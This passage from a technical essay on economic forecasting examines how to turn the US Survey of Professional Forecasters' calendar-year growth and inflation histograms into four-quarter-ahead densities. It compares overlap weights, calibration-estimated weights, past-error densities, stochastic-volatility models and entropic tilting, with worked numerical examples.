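The weights in each of the last two columns sum to 4. In the combination, only 1.875 falls on the four quarters the analyst wants, while 1.75 falls on quarters with published data and 0.375 on quarters beyond the window.

This affects the centre of the distribution. In the first section's example, GDP rose from 100 to 103 over one year and then stayed flat. A forecaster who foresees this in the first quarter of the flat year reports annual-average growth of 1.5 percent. The overlap rule puts all its weight on that forecast, although the forecaster expects no growth over the coming four quarters.

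Actual differences can be this large or larger. *Data Insight* (2014), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that US GDP grew by 2.2 percent in 2013 on the annual-average measure and by 3.1 percent on the Q4/Q4 measure. From 1950 to 2013, the gap between the two measures had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The gap was most extreme just before and after recessions.

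### How narrow the overlap mixture is

Ganics and colleagues note that analysts could apply overlap weights to densities, but that the properties of the result are unknown. The calculation below gives the variance in a simple case. It does not come from their paper or the others above.

Assume that quarterly growth rates are independent, each with variance *s*², and that the current-year and next-year densities have the same mean. The forecaster has data up to the previous quarter, knows the variances and reports them accurately. Growth over the coming four quarters then has variance 4*s*², because none of the four rates is known yet.

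For annual-average growth, each quarter without data adds its squared weight times *s*² to the variance. In the third-quarter round, two quarters of the current year have no data. Their weights are ½ and ¼, so the variance is (0.25 + 0.0625)*s*², or 0.31*s*². For next year, only the first of the seven quarters has data, and the other six give a variance of 2.69*s*². An equal mixture of the two forecasts has the average of these variances, 1.50*s*².

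| Round | Current-year variance | Next-year variance | Overlap weights | Variance of mixture | Standard deviation relative to correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.88*s*² | 2.75*s*² | 1 and 0 | 1.88*s*² | 68% |
| Second | 0.88*s*² | 2.75*s*² | ¾ and ¼ | 1.34*s*² | 58% |
| Third | 0.31*s*² | 2.69*s*² | ½ and ½ | 1.50*s*² | 61% |
| Fourth | 0.06*s*² | 2.44*s*² | ¼ and ¾ | 1.84*s*² | 68% |

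If *s* is 0.5 percentage points, the correct standard deviation is 1.0 in every round, while the mixture's is between 0.58 and 0.68. In the first-quarter round, the nominal 70 percent interval would contain the outcome only about 52 percent of the time, even if centred correctly. The mixture's spread also still varies with the season, which the weights were supposed to prevent.

The other two methods do worse. In the third-quarter round, averaging quantiles gives a variance of 1.21*s*² for normal densities, and averaging the variables gives 0.97*s*². The second figure uses a correlation of 0.48, which is implied by the quarters that the two years share and is close to the 0.5 in the earlier example.

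A difference between the two means would widen the mixture. In the third-quarter round, however, the means would have to differ by 3.2*s* to raise the mixture's variance to 4*s*². When *s* is 0.5, that is 1.6 points, a large difference outside a recession.

Changing the weights can't fully correct the variance, because even with all the weight on the next-year density, it is at most 2.75*s*², which makes the standard deviation at most 83 percent of the correct value. If weights estimated from past outcomes produce a calibrated density, then either quarterly growth is persistent, the two means are often far apart, or forecasters report wider distributions than this calculation assumes.

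The first-quarter 2026 histograms gave some reason to expect wider distributions, at least for the current year. The percentages in the table therefore show only the effect of the weighting. A later section covers how often actual outcomes fell inside the intervals.

### Q4/Q4 targets and persistence

The overlap rule works much better with Q4/Q4 densities, such as those for core CPI and core PCE inflation. The current-year variance is *s*² for each quarter still without data, so it falls from 4*s*² in the first round to 3*s*², 2*s*² and *s*² in the next three. The next-year variance is 4*s*² in every round. The overlap mixtures therefore have variances of 4*s*², 3.25*s*², 3*s*² and 3.25*s*², so their standard deviation is correct in the first round and 10 to 13 percent too small in the other three.

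Independence is a strong assumption, particularly for inflation. If a surprise in one quarter carries over into the next, errors build up with the horizon. This widens the next-year density relative to the current-year one, but also widens the correct four-quarter density. The next table repeats the calculation for growth rates that follow a first-order autoregression, in which a fixed share of each quarter's deviation from the average carries over to the next. It shows the mixture's standard deviation as a percentage of the correct density's.

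| Target and share carried over | First round | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual average, 0 | 68% | 58% | 61% | 68% |
| Annual average, 0.5 | 63% | 58% | 65% | 69% |
| Annual average, 0.8 | 58% | 62% | 70% | 70% |
| Q4/Q4, 0 | 100% | 90% | 87% | 90% |
| Q4/Q4, 0.5 | 100% | 87% | 85% | 92% |
| Q4/Q4, 0.8 | 100% | 90% | 92% | 99% |

Persistence changes how the error in the mixture's width varies over the year but doesn't remove it. For annual averages, the mixture is at least 30 percent too narrow in every round, even when 80 percent of a surprise carries over. Persistence that strong does make the next-year density more useful. On its own, that density is about 10 percent too wide in the second round and slightly too narrow in the third, so different weights could produce roughly the right spread in those rounds.

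For Q4/Q4 targets, an analyst can do better by adding variances instead of mixing. All of the remaining uncertainty about the current year concerns quarters inside the window, so it should count in full. Only part of next year falls inside the window. The variance is therefore approximately

current-year variance + ((*q* − 1)/4) × next-year variance

With independent quarters, this gives a variance of exactly 4*s*² in every round. In the third round, for example, the variance is 2*s*² plus half of 4*s*². If 50 or 80 percent of a surprise carries over, the standard deviation is between 94 and 101 percent of the correct value. To get the matching mean, the analyst subtracts published growth from the current-year forecast and adds the same share of the next-year forecast, as in the August inflation example.

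This method still requires the analyst to assume a shape for the combined distribution, such as the normal, and forecasters to report their spreads accurately. It does not work for annual averages, because the current-year and next-year figures both depend on some of the quarters that have no data yet, and give those quarters unequal weights. For GDP growth and GDP prices, the analyst needs either weights estimated from past outcomes or a density built from the quarterly point forecasts.

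## Estimating the weights from past outcomes

Overlap weights depend only on the calendar, so they are the same for growth and inflation, and in calm years and recessions. Ganics and colleagues (2024) instead estimate the weights from past outcomes. They try different weights on earlier survey rounds and keep the ones that would have given the most evenly spread PITs.

### How the method works

The estimator comes from *Optimal density forecast combinations* (Gánics, 2017), an earlier paper by one of the three authors. Gánics searches for the weights that make the PITs as evenly distributed as possible, rather than using PITs to test a finished density forecast.

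Let *F*₀ and *F*₁ be the cumulative distributions fitted to the current-year and next-year histograms of one round. If the round took place in quarter *q*, the mixture is

*F*(*y*) = *w*_q *F*₀(*y*) + (1 − *w*_q) *F*₁(*y*)

with *w*_q between 0 and 1. Inserting the actual outcome for *y* gives that round's PIT. The outcome here is four-quarter growth, starting from the last quarter with data when the panel answered, and calculated from the first published figures. The histograms are about annual-average growth. Ganics and colleagues accept this mismatch on purpose and rely on the weights to adjust for it.

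To measure how even the PITs are, take any value *r* between 0 and 1 and compare it with the share of PITs at or below it:

Ψ(*r*) = (share of PITs ≤ *r*) − *r*

If the PITs were perfectly even, Ψ would be zero everywhere. The Anderson–Darling criterion adds up the squared gaps:

∫₀¹ Ψ(*r*)² / [*r*(1 − *r*)] d*r*

The denominator is small near 0 and 1, so gaps in the tails count for more. The estimated weights minimize this integral. Gánics also tried minimizing the largest single gap (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov criterion) and the same integral without the denominator (Cramér–von Mises). In simulations, the Anderson–Darling version usually gave the most accurate weights of the three.

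For *n* PITs sorted from the smallest, *u*₁, to the largest, *u*ₙ, the integral equals

−1 − (1/*n*²) Σᵢ (2*i* − 1) [ln *u*ᵢ + ln(1 − *u*ₙ₊₁₋ᵢ)]

which a spreadsheet can handle.

### An example with five outcomes

This example uses five third-quarter rounds and assumes, for simplicity, that both densities were the same in every round. As in the August example, the current-year density is normal with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the next-year density is normal with a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Growth over the four quarters following each round was 1.6, 2.2, 2.7, 3.1 and 3.5 percent. The table gives the PITs for four weights on the current year.

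| Outcome | Weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.35 | Weight 0 | Perfectly even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 2.2 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 3.1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 3.5 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Anderson–Darling distance | 0.53 | 0.039 | 0.028 | 0.073 | 0.026 |

If the current-year density gets all the weight, the two lowest outcomes have PITs close to zero because that density is too narrow and centred too high. If the next-year density gets all the weight, three of the five PITs are above 0.6. The best weight is about 0.35, a little below the overlap weight of 0.5.

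A small change in the weight moves a PIT by *F*₀(*y*) − *F*₁(*y*) times that change. For the outcome of 3.5, the two curves give 0.89 and 0.92, so this round has almost no influence on the choice of weight. For 2.7, they give 0.23 and 0.65, so that round has much more influence. Most of the information about the weight therefore comes from rounds in which the two densities differ a lot. For GDP growth, these tend to be in recessions and recoveries.

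Five outcomes are far too few in practice. If the lowest had been 3.3 instead of 1.6, the best weight would have been about 0.86.

### Four weights from two parameters

The method needs a separate weight for each quarter of the year. Even 100 quarterly rounds would leave only 25 outcomes for each weight, as Ganics and colleagues point out, so they tie the four together with a function that has two parameters:

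*w*_q = exp(θ₁*q* + θ₂*q*²), for *q* = 1, 2, 3, 4

The exponential keeps the weights positive. They also require that no weight exceeds 1 and that the current year's weight never rises from one quarter to the next, which means

θ₁ + *k*θ₂ ≤ 0, for *k* = 1, 3, 5 and 7

The function can come close to the overlap rule. Setting θ₁ to 0.12 and θ₂ to −0.12 gives weights of 1.00, 0.79, 0.49 and 0.24, compared with overlap weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. If the overlap rule had fit past outcomes best, the estimated weights could have been very close to it.

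The current-year weight plausibly falls through the year, since less and less of the coming four quarters lies in the current year. However, Ganics and colleagues imposed this restriction after seeing the pattern in estimates from the full sample, so their real-time weights contain a little hindsight.

They estimated θ₁ and θ₂ from the latest 60 rounds with known outcomes, because earlier work had found that the survey's calibration changes over time. In 1997Q4, the newest GDP figure was for 1997Q3, which completed the outcome for the 1996Q4 round. The next three rounds had no outcome yet, so the window ran from 1981Q3 to 1996Q4, without the two faulty rounds of 1985 and 1986. They applied the resulting fourth-quarter weight to the 1997Q4 histograms to get a density for growth up to 1998Q3. The following quarter, they moved the window forward by one round and estimated θ₁ and θ₂ again.

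Repeating this up to 2020Q1 produces 90 densities, each of which uses only data available at the time. (The sample dates imply 153 usable rounds in all. The figure of 142 in their paper, also given earlier in this text, fits an older version of the sample that ended in 2017.)

### The estimated weights

For GDP growth, the current year's weight is highest in the first quarter and lowest in the fourth. It also changes considerably over the longer run. The overlap weights gave a much tighter growth density than the estimated weights, which is consistent with the earlier calculation that the overlap mixture is too narrow.

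For inflation, nearly all the weight goes to the current year in every quarter. In the 1997Q4 round, the estimates were θ₁ = 0.0015 and θ₂ = −0.0015, which imply current-year weights of 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98 for the four quarters. Ganics and colleagues checked whether the criterion was flat, so that any weight would have done about as well, and found that it generally was not. Their explanation is that the next-year inflation densities were so badly calibrated that including them would have made the combination worse.

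This is a strange result for a conversion to a fixed horizon. In November, the density for inflation over the coming four quarters is almost entirely the density for the current year's annual average, even though only one quarter of that year still has no data. If quarterly rates were independent and respondents reported their uncertainty accurately, the current-year density would have only an eighth of the correct standard deviation. That this weighting still came out best suggests that respondents' current-year histograms were much wider than the remaining uncertainty about that year's inflation justified. Wide bins and disagreement between respondents may both have contributed.

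The result is also nearly the opposite of what Knüppel and Vladu found for point forecasts, where the best weight on the current year was close to zero. They chose weights to approximate the forecast that respondents would have given for the coming four quarters. The calibration weights are chosen only to fit the outcomes, and a density for the wrong period can fit them if its centre and width happen to be about right.

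### The two peaks of 2009

In the second quarter of 2009, the combined density for GDP growth from the first quarter of 2009 to the first quarter of 2010 had two clear peaks. The actual outcome was very close to the upper peak, but when Ganics and colleagues used skew *t* curves, the lower peak had more of the probability. The density from a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR), a statistical model that forecasts several series jointly from their past values, had a single, very wide peak. Two densities built from survey point forecasts and their past errors also had one peak each, below the actual outcome.

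Ganics and colleagues warn that the two peaks come from mixing two very different densities. If the survey had asked directly about the coming four quarters, the answers might not have had two peaks. Much of the 2009 annual average depended on quarters with published data, so the lower peak largely reflected output that the economy had lost before the four quarters began, rather than the risk of a second slump.

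They are less cautious elsewhere in the paper, where they say that such densities emphasise how serious the situation was and the need for action. They cite some independent support for this view from Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, who related growth to financial conditions and found two peaks in its distribution around the same recession. There may well have been two scenarios in 2009, but the survey mixture would have had two peaks even if there had not been.

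Two peaks also affect how an analyst should report intervals. A standard 50 percent interval runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile and can include the unlikely values between the peaks. The shortest set of values with the same total probability, called the highest density region, can leave them out. For some forecasts around the end of 2009, this region split into separate ranges. Such cases were rare and brief and hardly affect the method's average performance.

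### Calibration or belief

A density with estimated weights is a recalibrated forecast, which combines the panel's answers with 15 years of data on how such answers compared with outcomes. If it gives a 20 percent probability of growth below 1 percent, the average respondent might have said 10 or 30 percent.

This is fine for a central bank that wants to know how likely weak growth is. But using these densities to test whether forecasters are overconfident would be circular, because the weights were chosen to offset any overconfidence. The recalibrated densities also seem a poor fit for economic models of how people learn, a use Ganics and colleagues suggest, because such models require what forecasters believed at the time, including their mistakes.

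They report one experiment in which the true fixed-horizon density is known. They used the BVAR to produce density forecasts for the survey's two calendar years, combined these using estimated weights, and compared the result with the model's own density for the coming four quarters. In the second quarter of 2008, the estimated weights for growth were 0.04 on the current year and 0.96 on the next. The combined density had two peaks, while the model's own had one. The current-year density was several times as tall as the next-year density, so a weight of 4 percent was enough to create a second peak.

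Over the whole sample, the combination was somewhat better calibrated than the model's own density for growth but worse calibrated for inflation. Ganics and colleagues reply that they aimed for calibration and never tried to recover the model's density. That is fair, but it means we shouldn't treat the result as the density respondents would have given.

Calibration is also an incomplete aim. They argue that all users should prefer a correctly calibrated density, however they weigh forecast errors. This is true of a density that is correct given all the available information, but evenly distributed PITs are a weaker condition. A forecaster who ignores all news and gives the long-run distribution of growth every quarter will also have even PITs in the long run. Gánics shows that a model missing an important variable can pass in the same way, and that in such cases more than one set of weights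 may satisfy the criterion.

### Limits of the estimates

Sixty rounds contain less information than 60 independent outcomes would, because each four-quarter outcome shares three quarters with the next. A window therefore covers only about 15 separate years. In one of Gánics's simulations, the true density was a mixture of two densities with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the estimator was also given a third, irrelevant density with a similar mean and spread. With 80 outcomes, it still gave the irrelevant density an average weight of 0.15, with a standard deviation of almost 0.3. He concludes that 200 outcomes are often enough for fairly precise weights, though 80 were plenty when the densities were far apart. The survey method's weights are easier to estimate because it combines only two densities, but these are often close together.

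Weights can also end up at the edge of the allowed range, as the inflation weights do. *Practical considerations for optimal weights in density forecast combination* (2013) recommends setting aside an additional training period for the weights to make such corner solutions less likely, but the US survey hardly has enough data for that.

Weights estimated before a change in the survey's bins may also be wrong after it, because respondents report wider distributions on wider bins. In the first window, 40 of the 60 rounds had two-point bins, but the analyst then applied the weights to histograms with one-point bins. By my count, 40 of the 90 growth densities rely on windows that include the change of 1992, and for inflation another 21 rely on windows that include the change of 2014. Ganics and colleagues use each round's own bin edges but do not correct for the effect of bin width on the reported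 distributions. An analyst could correct the spreads before estimating the weights.

The single weight for each quarter also combines two adjustments, one for the difference between calendar-year and four-quarter growth and one for densities that are too wide, too narrow or off-centre. The estimates don't separate the two, so a weight near 1 for inflation doesn't mean that the next-year answers contain no useful information. If forecasters start to report their uncertainty more accurately, the old weights will be wrong for them, and weights estimated over a 15-year window will adapt slowly.

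The mean of a mixture lies between the means of its two parts, so no choice of weights can correct two forecasts that are both too high. The mixture can be wider than both parts only if their means differ, and in the August example no weights give a standard deviation above 0.8. If the correct standard deviation were 1.0, putting all the weight on the next year would come closest.

More flexible combinations avoid this limit. *Combining Predictive Distributions* discusses a spread-adjusted pool, which stretches or shrinks each density before mixing, and a beta-transformed pool, which passes the mixture's cumulative probabilities through a beta distribution. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (2024) replaces each fixed weight with a function, so that estimating the weights also recalibrates the densities. A single stretch factor would be a natural addition to the survey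 method because the weight could then better account for the difference in target, but it would be one more parameter to estimate from about 15 separate years.

### Other aims for the weights

The analyst can choose weights that maximise the average log score, which is the logarithm of the density at the actual outcome:

(1/*n*) Σₜ ln[*w* *f*₀(*y*ₜ) + (1 − *w*) *f*₁(*y*ₜ)]

where *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the two density curves in round *t*. In the five-outcome example, the best weight by this measure is 0.36, almost the same as before. In Gánics's simulations, these weights were about as precise as the Anderson–Darling ones. Unlike even PITs, a high log score requires the density to be high near the outcome in each particular round, so a forecaster who ignores the news will score worse than one who uses it well. *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* uses the log score to weight individual euro-area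 forecasters, and finds that this works even with many of them if the weights are constrained.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a penalty for the distance between the forecast distribution and the outcome, could serve the same purpose. It is less sensitive than the log score to outcomes far out in a tail. Someone interested mainly in recessions could instead keep the Anderson–Darling criterion and apply it only to the lowest PITs, but Gánics warns this takes a considerably larger sample.

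The method can also convert the survey's annual-average forecasts into a density for Q4/Q4 growth, the definition that Federal Reserve policymakers use. Ganics and colleagues did this for 2017 and compared the result with the range that policymakers published in March of that year. The survey density had a narrower 70 percent interval and a higher mean, which was closer to the actual outcome, but one year is too little to judge by.

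The weights can also be chosen without using past outcomes. Ganics and colleagues suggest treating the current-year density from each fourth-quarter round as a one-quarter-ahead forecast, and choosing weights in the other three quarters to reproduce it. I doubt this would work for annual averages, because a mixture can't be narrower than both of its parts. In the earlier calculation, the fourth-quarter density had a variance of only 0.06*s*², while the narrowest density in any other round had a variance of 0.31*s*².

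The ECB survey allows a better approach because it also collects rolling one-year densities. An analyst could estimate the weights that bring the calendar-year mixture closest to the rolling density. Unlike the calibration weights, these would be chosen to match what forecasters believe.

In early 2020, Ganics and colleagues thought the ECB survey was too short to estimate the weights this way. That objection now looks weaker, because the survey has since grown to 112 quarterly rounds and each round gives a whole distribution to match instead of a single outcome. Using the resulting weights for the US survey would still require assuming that American and European forecasters relate the two horizons in the same way.

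## Building the density from point forecasts and past errors

An analyst can centre a one-year-ahead density on the US survey's quarterly point forecasts and set its spread from the size of past forecast errors. The quarterly forecasts already cover the coming year, so the analyst does not have to mix forecasts for two calendar years.

Central banks often base the width of their fan charts on past forecast errors. According to *Modeling Time-Varying Uncertainty of Multiple-Horizon Forecast Errors* (Clark, McCracken and Mertens, 2018), the Federal Reserve uses 20 years of errors, the Bank of England uses information that includes the previous 10 years, and the Reserve Bank of Australia uses errors going back to 1993. The main difficulty is deciding which past errors are still a good guide to future ones.

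### The past-error density

Suppose that in a third-quarter round the panel's forecasts of GDP growth for the current quarter and the next three are 1.6, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.2 percent at annual rates. Growth over the four quarters is then

(1.016 × 1.020 × 1.022 × 1.022)^(1/4) − 1 = 2.0 percent

Respondents also forecast a fifth quarter, so an analyst can start the window after the survey quarter by dropping the first forecast and adding the fifth.

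To estimate the spread, the analyst makes the same calculation for earlier rounds and subtracts each four-quarter forecast from the growth that followed. Suppose the last eight errors were 0.4, −0.9, 1.2, 0.3, −1.6, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7 points. The average of their squares is 0.805, and its square root is 0.90. The past-error density is a normal distribution with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.90. Its 70 percent interval runs from 1.1 to 2.9 percent, and the probability of negative growth is 1.3 percent.

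Ganics and colleagues used this method with 60 errors instead of eight. For the 1997Q4 round, they compared the four-quarter forecasts from the 1982Q1 to 1996Q4 rounds with growth rates from the GDP data available in 1997Q4. Those data included up to 15 years of revisions, so part of each measured error reflects changes in the statistics. This may make the density a little too wide for predicting first-published figures. It was by far the widest of the densities they compared for GDP growth.

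They also average the squared errors without first subtracting the mean error. If forecasters have been half a point too optimistic for years, the density gets wider but its centre does not move.

The method needs only a long record of point forecasts and outcomes, and does not use respondents' stated probabilities. However, the analyst has to assume that the next error will come from the same distribution as the last 60. The spread is the same whether the panel predicts a boom or a slump, and the normal distribution rules out skew. A shorter window adapts faster but gives a noisier estimate of the spread, particularly since four-quarter errors overlap.

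In 2018, Clements used past errors to build densities for the survey's calendar years. Krüger and Plett explain that this fixed-event version still takes its errors from fixed-horizon forecasts, so it also requires a survey with quarterly forecasts. It is useful for checking the histograms directly, because both distributions describe the same calendar year.

### Splitting an error into revisions

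The error of a one-year forecast becomes known only a year later. Clark, McCracken and Mertens (2020) get more timely information by splitting the error into parts.

Suppose that four successive survey rounds gave forecasts of 2.2, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.8 percent for growth in the same quarter, the last of them in the quarter itself. Growth then came in at 2.6 percent. The first forecast was 0.4 points too low, and this error is the sum of three revisions and a final miss:

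0.4 = (2.0 − 2.2) + (1.5 − 2.0) + (1.8 − 1.5) + (2.6 − 1.8)

The final miss is called the nowcast error, because a forecast of the current quarter is a nowcast. In general,

error *h* quarters ahead = nowcast error + the *h* revisions made on the way

Each round of the US survey adds five numbers: the nowcast error for the previous quarter and the revisions to the forecasts for the current quarter and the next three. The forecast for four quarters ahead has no earlier forecast to compare it with. These five numbers contain the same information as the errors at all horizons, but they are available sooner.

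Revisions are also easier to model than forecast errors. Forecast errors for overlapping periods are correlated because they share the same surprises. But if forecasters use their information efficiently, their next revision is unpredictable, so revisions from different rounds are uncorrelated and their variances add up. The next table shows this with invented standard deviations for quarterly growth at annual rates.

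| Quarter to forecast | Component added | Its standard deviation | Standard deviation of the forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | Nowcast error | 1.6 | 1.60 |
| One quarter ahead | Revision to the current-quarter forecast | 0.8 | 1.79 |
| Two quarters ahead | Revision to the one-quarter-ahead forecast | 0.5 | 1.86 |
| Three quarters ahead | Revision to the two-quarters-ahead forecast | 0.4 | 1.90 |

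Four-quarter growth is roughly the average of the four quarterly rates. Its error contains four nowcast errors, three revisions of the next kind, two of the next and one of the last. If all of them are uncorrelated, its variance is

(4 × 1.6² + 3 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.5² + 0.4²) / 16 = 0.80

and its standard deviation is 0.90. But news that arrives in one round usually moves the forecasts for several quarters in the same direction. If the components from the same round were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation would be 1.31. The model therefore has to include these correlations, which Clark and colleagues estimate along with the variances.

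They also let the variances change over time, an approach called stochastic volatility. The logarithm of each variance equals its value in the previous quarter plus a random change, and the changes can be correlated across horizons. In their estimates, peak volatility is typically three to four times its lowest level. Volatility falls in the 1980s and rises temporarily around recessions.

To produce a density, the analyst simulates the future many times:

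1. Draw a path for the variances over the coming quarters.
2. Draw standard normal shocks for the same quarters.
3. Multiply the shocks by the simulated standard deviations.
4. Apply the estimated correlations, which turns the shocks into nowcast errors and revisions.
5. Add these up to get a forecast error for each quarter.

Ganics and colleagues then add each simulated set of errors to the survey's point forecasts and chain the four quarters together. The resulting growth rates form the density, which is almost symmetric but has fatter tails than a normal curve because future volatility is uncertain.

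This method needs fixed-horizon forecasts for an unbroken sequence of horizons. The US data go back to 1969 for GDP growth and GDP prices but only to 1981 for consumer prices. Like the simple past-error density, the method does not use the histograms. It requires much less stability than that density, because the typical size of an error can change from quarter to quarter. The analyst still has to assume that volatility changes gradually and that revisions are unpredictable.

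The second assumption is doubtful, since other researchers have found that professional forecasters adjust to news too slowly. Clark and colleagues therefore tried a version in which one round's revisions can help predict the next round's. A standard statistical criterion favoured this version for GDP growth, GDP prices and the Treasury bill rate, but not for unemployment or consumer prices. It improved some densities and made others worse, so the simpler version is a reasonable default.

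### Adding the annual forecasts

The quarterly forecasts stop four quarters after the survey quarter. *Constructing Fan Charts from the Ragged Edge of SPF Forecasts* (Clark, Ganics and Mertens, 2024) fits one model to the quarterly and annual point forecasts together to cover longer horizons. The "ragged edge" is the changing distance from the survey quarter to the end of the last calendar year on the survey form, which varies between 12 and 15 quarters for GDP growth.

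The model contains a forecast for every quarter, including quarters the survey does not ask about. An annual-average forecast is a weighted sum of these quarterly forecasts, with the triangular weights from the first section, so the model uses the annual forecasts to fill in the missing quarters. Beyond a certain horizon (12 quarters for GDP growth in recent data), it sets every forecast equal to a slowly changing long-run average.

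Inferring missing quarterly forecasts from annual ones can magnify small inconsistencies between them. In a third-quarter round, the quarterly forecasts run up to the third quarter of next year, so only the fourth quarter has to be inferred from next year's annual forecast. That quarter's annualised growth rate has a weight of 1/16 in the annual average, so a rounding discrepancy of 0.05 percentage points in the annual forecast would change the inferred rate by 0.8 points. The 2022 version of the model reproduced all the survey's point forecasts exactly. The 2024 version still matches the quarterly forecasts exactly but allows small measurement errors in the annual ones.

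The 2024 version also uses separate volatilities for forecasts of near and more distant quarters. Its shocks have fat tails, so an extreme quarter can occur without a lasting rise in volatility. A more general variant allows for biased forecasts.

For growth over the coming four quarters, the standard version is centred on the chained forecast, because the survey includes a forecast for every quarter in that window. The annual forecasts are worth the extra work mainly at longer horizons. They also help produce model distributions for the survey's calendar years, which an analyst can compare directly with the histograms.

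### Tilting towards the histograms

In *What Is the Predictive Value of SPF Point and Density Forecasts?* (Clark, Ganics and Mertens, 2022), the same team use such calendar-year distributions to bring in respondents' stated probabilities. Their method, entropic tilting, changes a distribution as little as possible to satisfy given conditions. Krueger, Clark and Ravazzolo (2014) earlier used it in *Using Entropic Tilting to Combine BVAR Forecasts with External Nowcasts* to adjust a BVAR to short-term forecasts from surveys and other models.

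The model produces *S* simulated futures, or draws, each with the weight *w*ₛ = 1/*S*. Tilting keeps the draws and changes their weights. Let *x*ₛ be calendar-year growth in draw *s*, *g*(*x*ₛ) the quantities that the conditions concern, and *ḡ* the values their averages must have. The new weights *v*ₛ minimise

Σₛ *v*ₛ ln(*v*ₛ / *w*ₛ)

subject to Σₛ *v*ₛ *g*(*x*ₛ) = *ḡ*, with weights that are not negative and sum to 1. The quantity to minimise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The solution has the form

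*v*ₛ = exp(γ′*g*(*x*ₛ)) / Σⱼ exp(γ′*g*(*x*ⱼ))

with one element of γ for each condition. A numerical search finds the values of γ that satisfy the conditions.

For a histogram, *g* contains one indicator per bin, equal to 1 if the draw falls in that bin and 0 otherwise. The average of an indicator is the bin's probability, so *ḡ* is the list of survey probabilities. With only one calendar year to match, all draws in the same bin get the same new weight, which can be calculated without a numerical search. The calculation multiplies each draw's weight by the survey's probability for its bin and divides by the model's probability for that bin.

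The next table does this for ten invented draws. Each draw is a complete path of quarterly growth, so it has a value for next year's annual average and another for the coming four quarters.

| Next year's growth | Model | Survey | Old weight per draw | New weight per draw | Growth over the coming four quarters in these draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 20% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.1, 0.7 |
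| 1 to 2 | 30% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.133 | 1.0, 1.6, 2.1 |
| 2 to 3 | 30% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.133 | 1.9, 2.4, 3.0 |
| 3 or more | 20% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.3, 4.1 |

The mean of four-quarter growth stays at 2.0, and its standard deviation falls from 1.21 to 0.96, even though the survey has no probabilities for this period. The divergence is 0.09. Other weights would also match the survey. For example, the whole 40 percent for the third bin could go on a single draw, but the divergence would then rise to 0.53.

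This approach avoids the earlier problems of fitting a curve to the histogram and choosing weights for two calendar years. The analyst needs neither step because the model's draws determine the distribution's shape inside each bin, including the open bins, and each draw already links annual growth to four-quarter growth.

That link is weakest in first-quarter rounds. Next year's annual-average growth depends on seven quarterly growth rates, whose weights sum to 4. The coming four quarters account for only 1.5 of this total in a first-quarter round, compared with 2.5 in the second quarter and 3 in the third and fourth. Early in the year, tilting to the next-year histogram therefore provides less information about the coming four quarters.

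Clark and colleagues match the survey histograms for several years at once. The 2013Q1 growth histograms for the next three calendar years have 11 bins each, which gives 30 conditions because the last bin's probability in each year follows from the other ten. They use 300,000 draws so that even unlikely bins contain some, since no set of weights could match a positive survey probability for a bin with no draws. They leave out the current-year histograms, which earlier studies had found to be much too wide.

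Tilting can also move the centre of the distribution. From 1992 to about 2012, the panel's point forecasts for next year's inflation were often below the means of its histograms, so tilting raised the model's inflation forecasts. An analyst who wants to use only the survey's information about uncertainty could first centre the histogram on the point forecast, or could tilt only to the histogram's variance.

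The conditions can have a strong effect. In the third quarter of 2007, versions of the model with changing and with constant volatility gave noticeably different distributions for growth in 2008, which became very similar after tilting. Over the full sample, however, the quarterly densities from the two versions remained quite different, so annual histograms seem to contain limited information about individual quarters.

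Tilting also uses the survey's probabilities without adjustment, so any effect of bin width remains. An analyst who accepts the earlier correction for that effect would have to apply it before tilting, and would then need a fitted curve after all.

### When only calendar-year forecasts exist

Many institutions publish point forecasts for the current year and the next, without a quarterly path or probabilities. Krüger and Plett developed their method for this case. Their German data contain 525 horizons with an average of only 2.5 errors each, too few for a separate estimate at each horizon. They therefore assume that the typical error rises smoothly with the horizon and use all the errors together.

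In their simplest version, the errors are normal, and the standard deviation *h* weeks before the end of the target year follows a logistic curve:

σ(*h*) = θ₁ / [1 + exp(−(*h* − θ₂)/θ₃)]

Here θ₁ is the level that the spread approaches at long horizons, θ₂ is the horizon at which it reaches half that level, and θ₃ determines how gradually it rises. Krüger and Plett choose the values that give the lowest average CRPS on past forecasts.

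With θ₁ = 1.8, θ₂ = 40 and θ₃ = 14, for example, the standard deviation is 0.26 at 15 weeks and 1.57 at 67 weeks. The corresponding 80 percent intervals are ±0.33 and ±2.01 points, close to the German intervals for mid-September in the first section.

Two other versions do not assume a normal distribution. One requires only that errors are equally likely in both directions and that large errors become more common as the horizon grows. The other also allows skewed distributions, but it needs more data and gave less reliable intervals in simulations with realistic sample sizes.

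All three versions produce fixed-event densities. At a 52-week horizon, the density is for annual-average growth in the coming calendar year, so it cannot replace a density for the next four quarters. Mixing two such densities with overlap weights would reintroduce the problems discussed in the earlier section.

This method needs only dated point forecasts, their target years and the outcomes. Its stability assumption is the strictest of all the methods here, since the distribution of errors may depend on the horizon but not on the year. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of forecasts, because the German forecasts cover only 32 target years and the errors of all forecasts for the same year reflect the same surprises.

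### How the spreads react to a shock

These methods behave very differently during the pandemic. In the May 2020 round, the newest GDP figure was for the first quarter, so the latest known four-quarter error hardly included the collapse. The simple past-error density would have had almost the same spread as before, even though forecasters were unusually uncertain.

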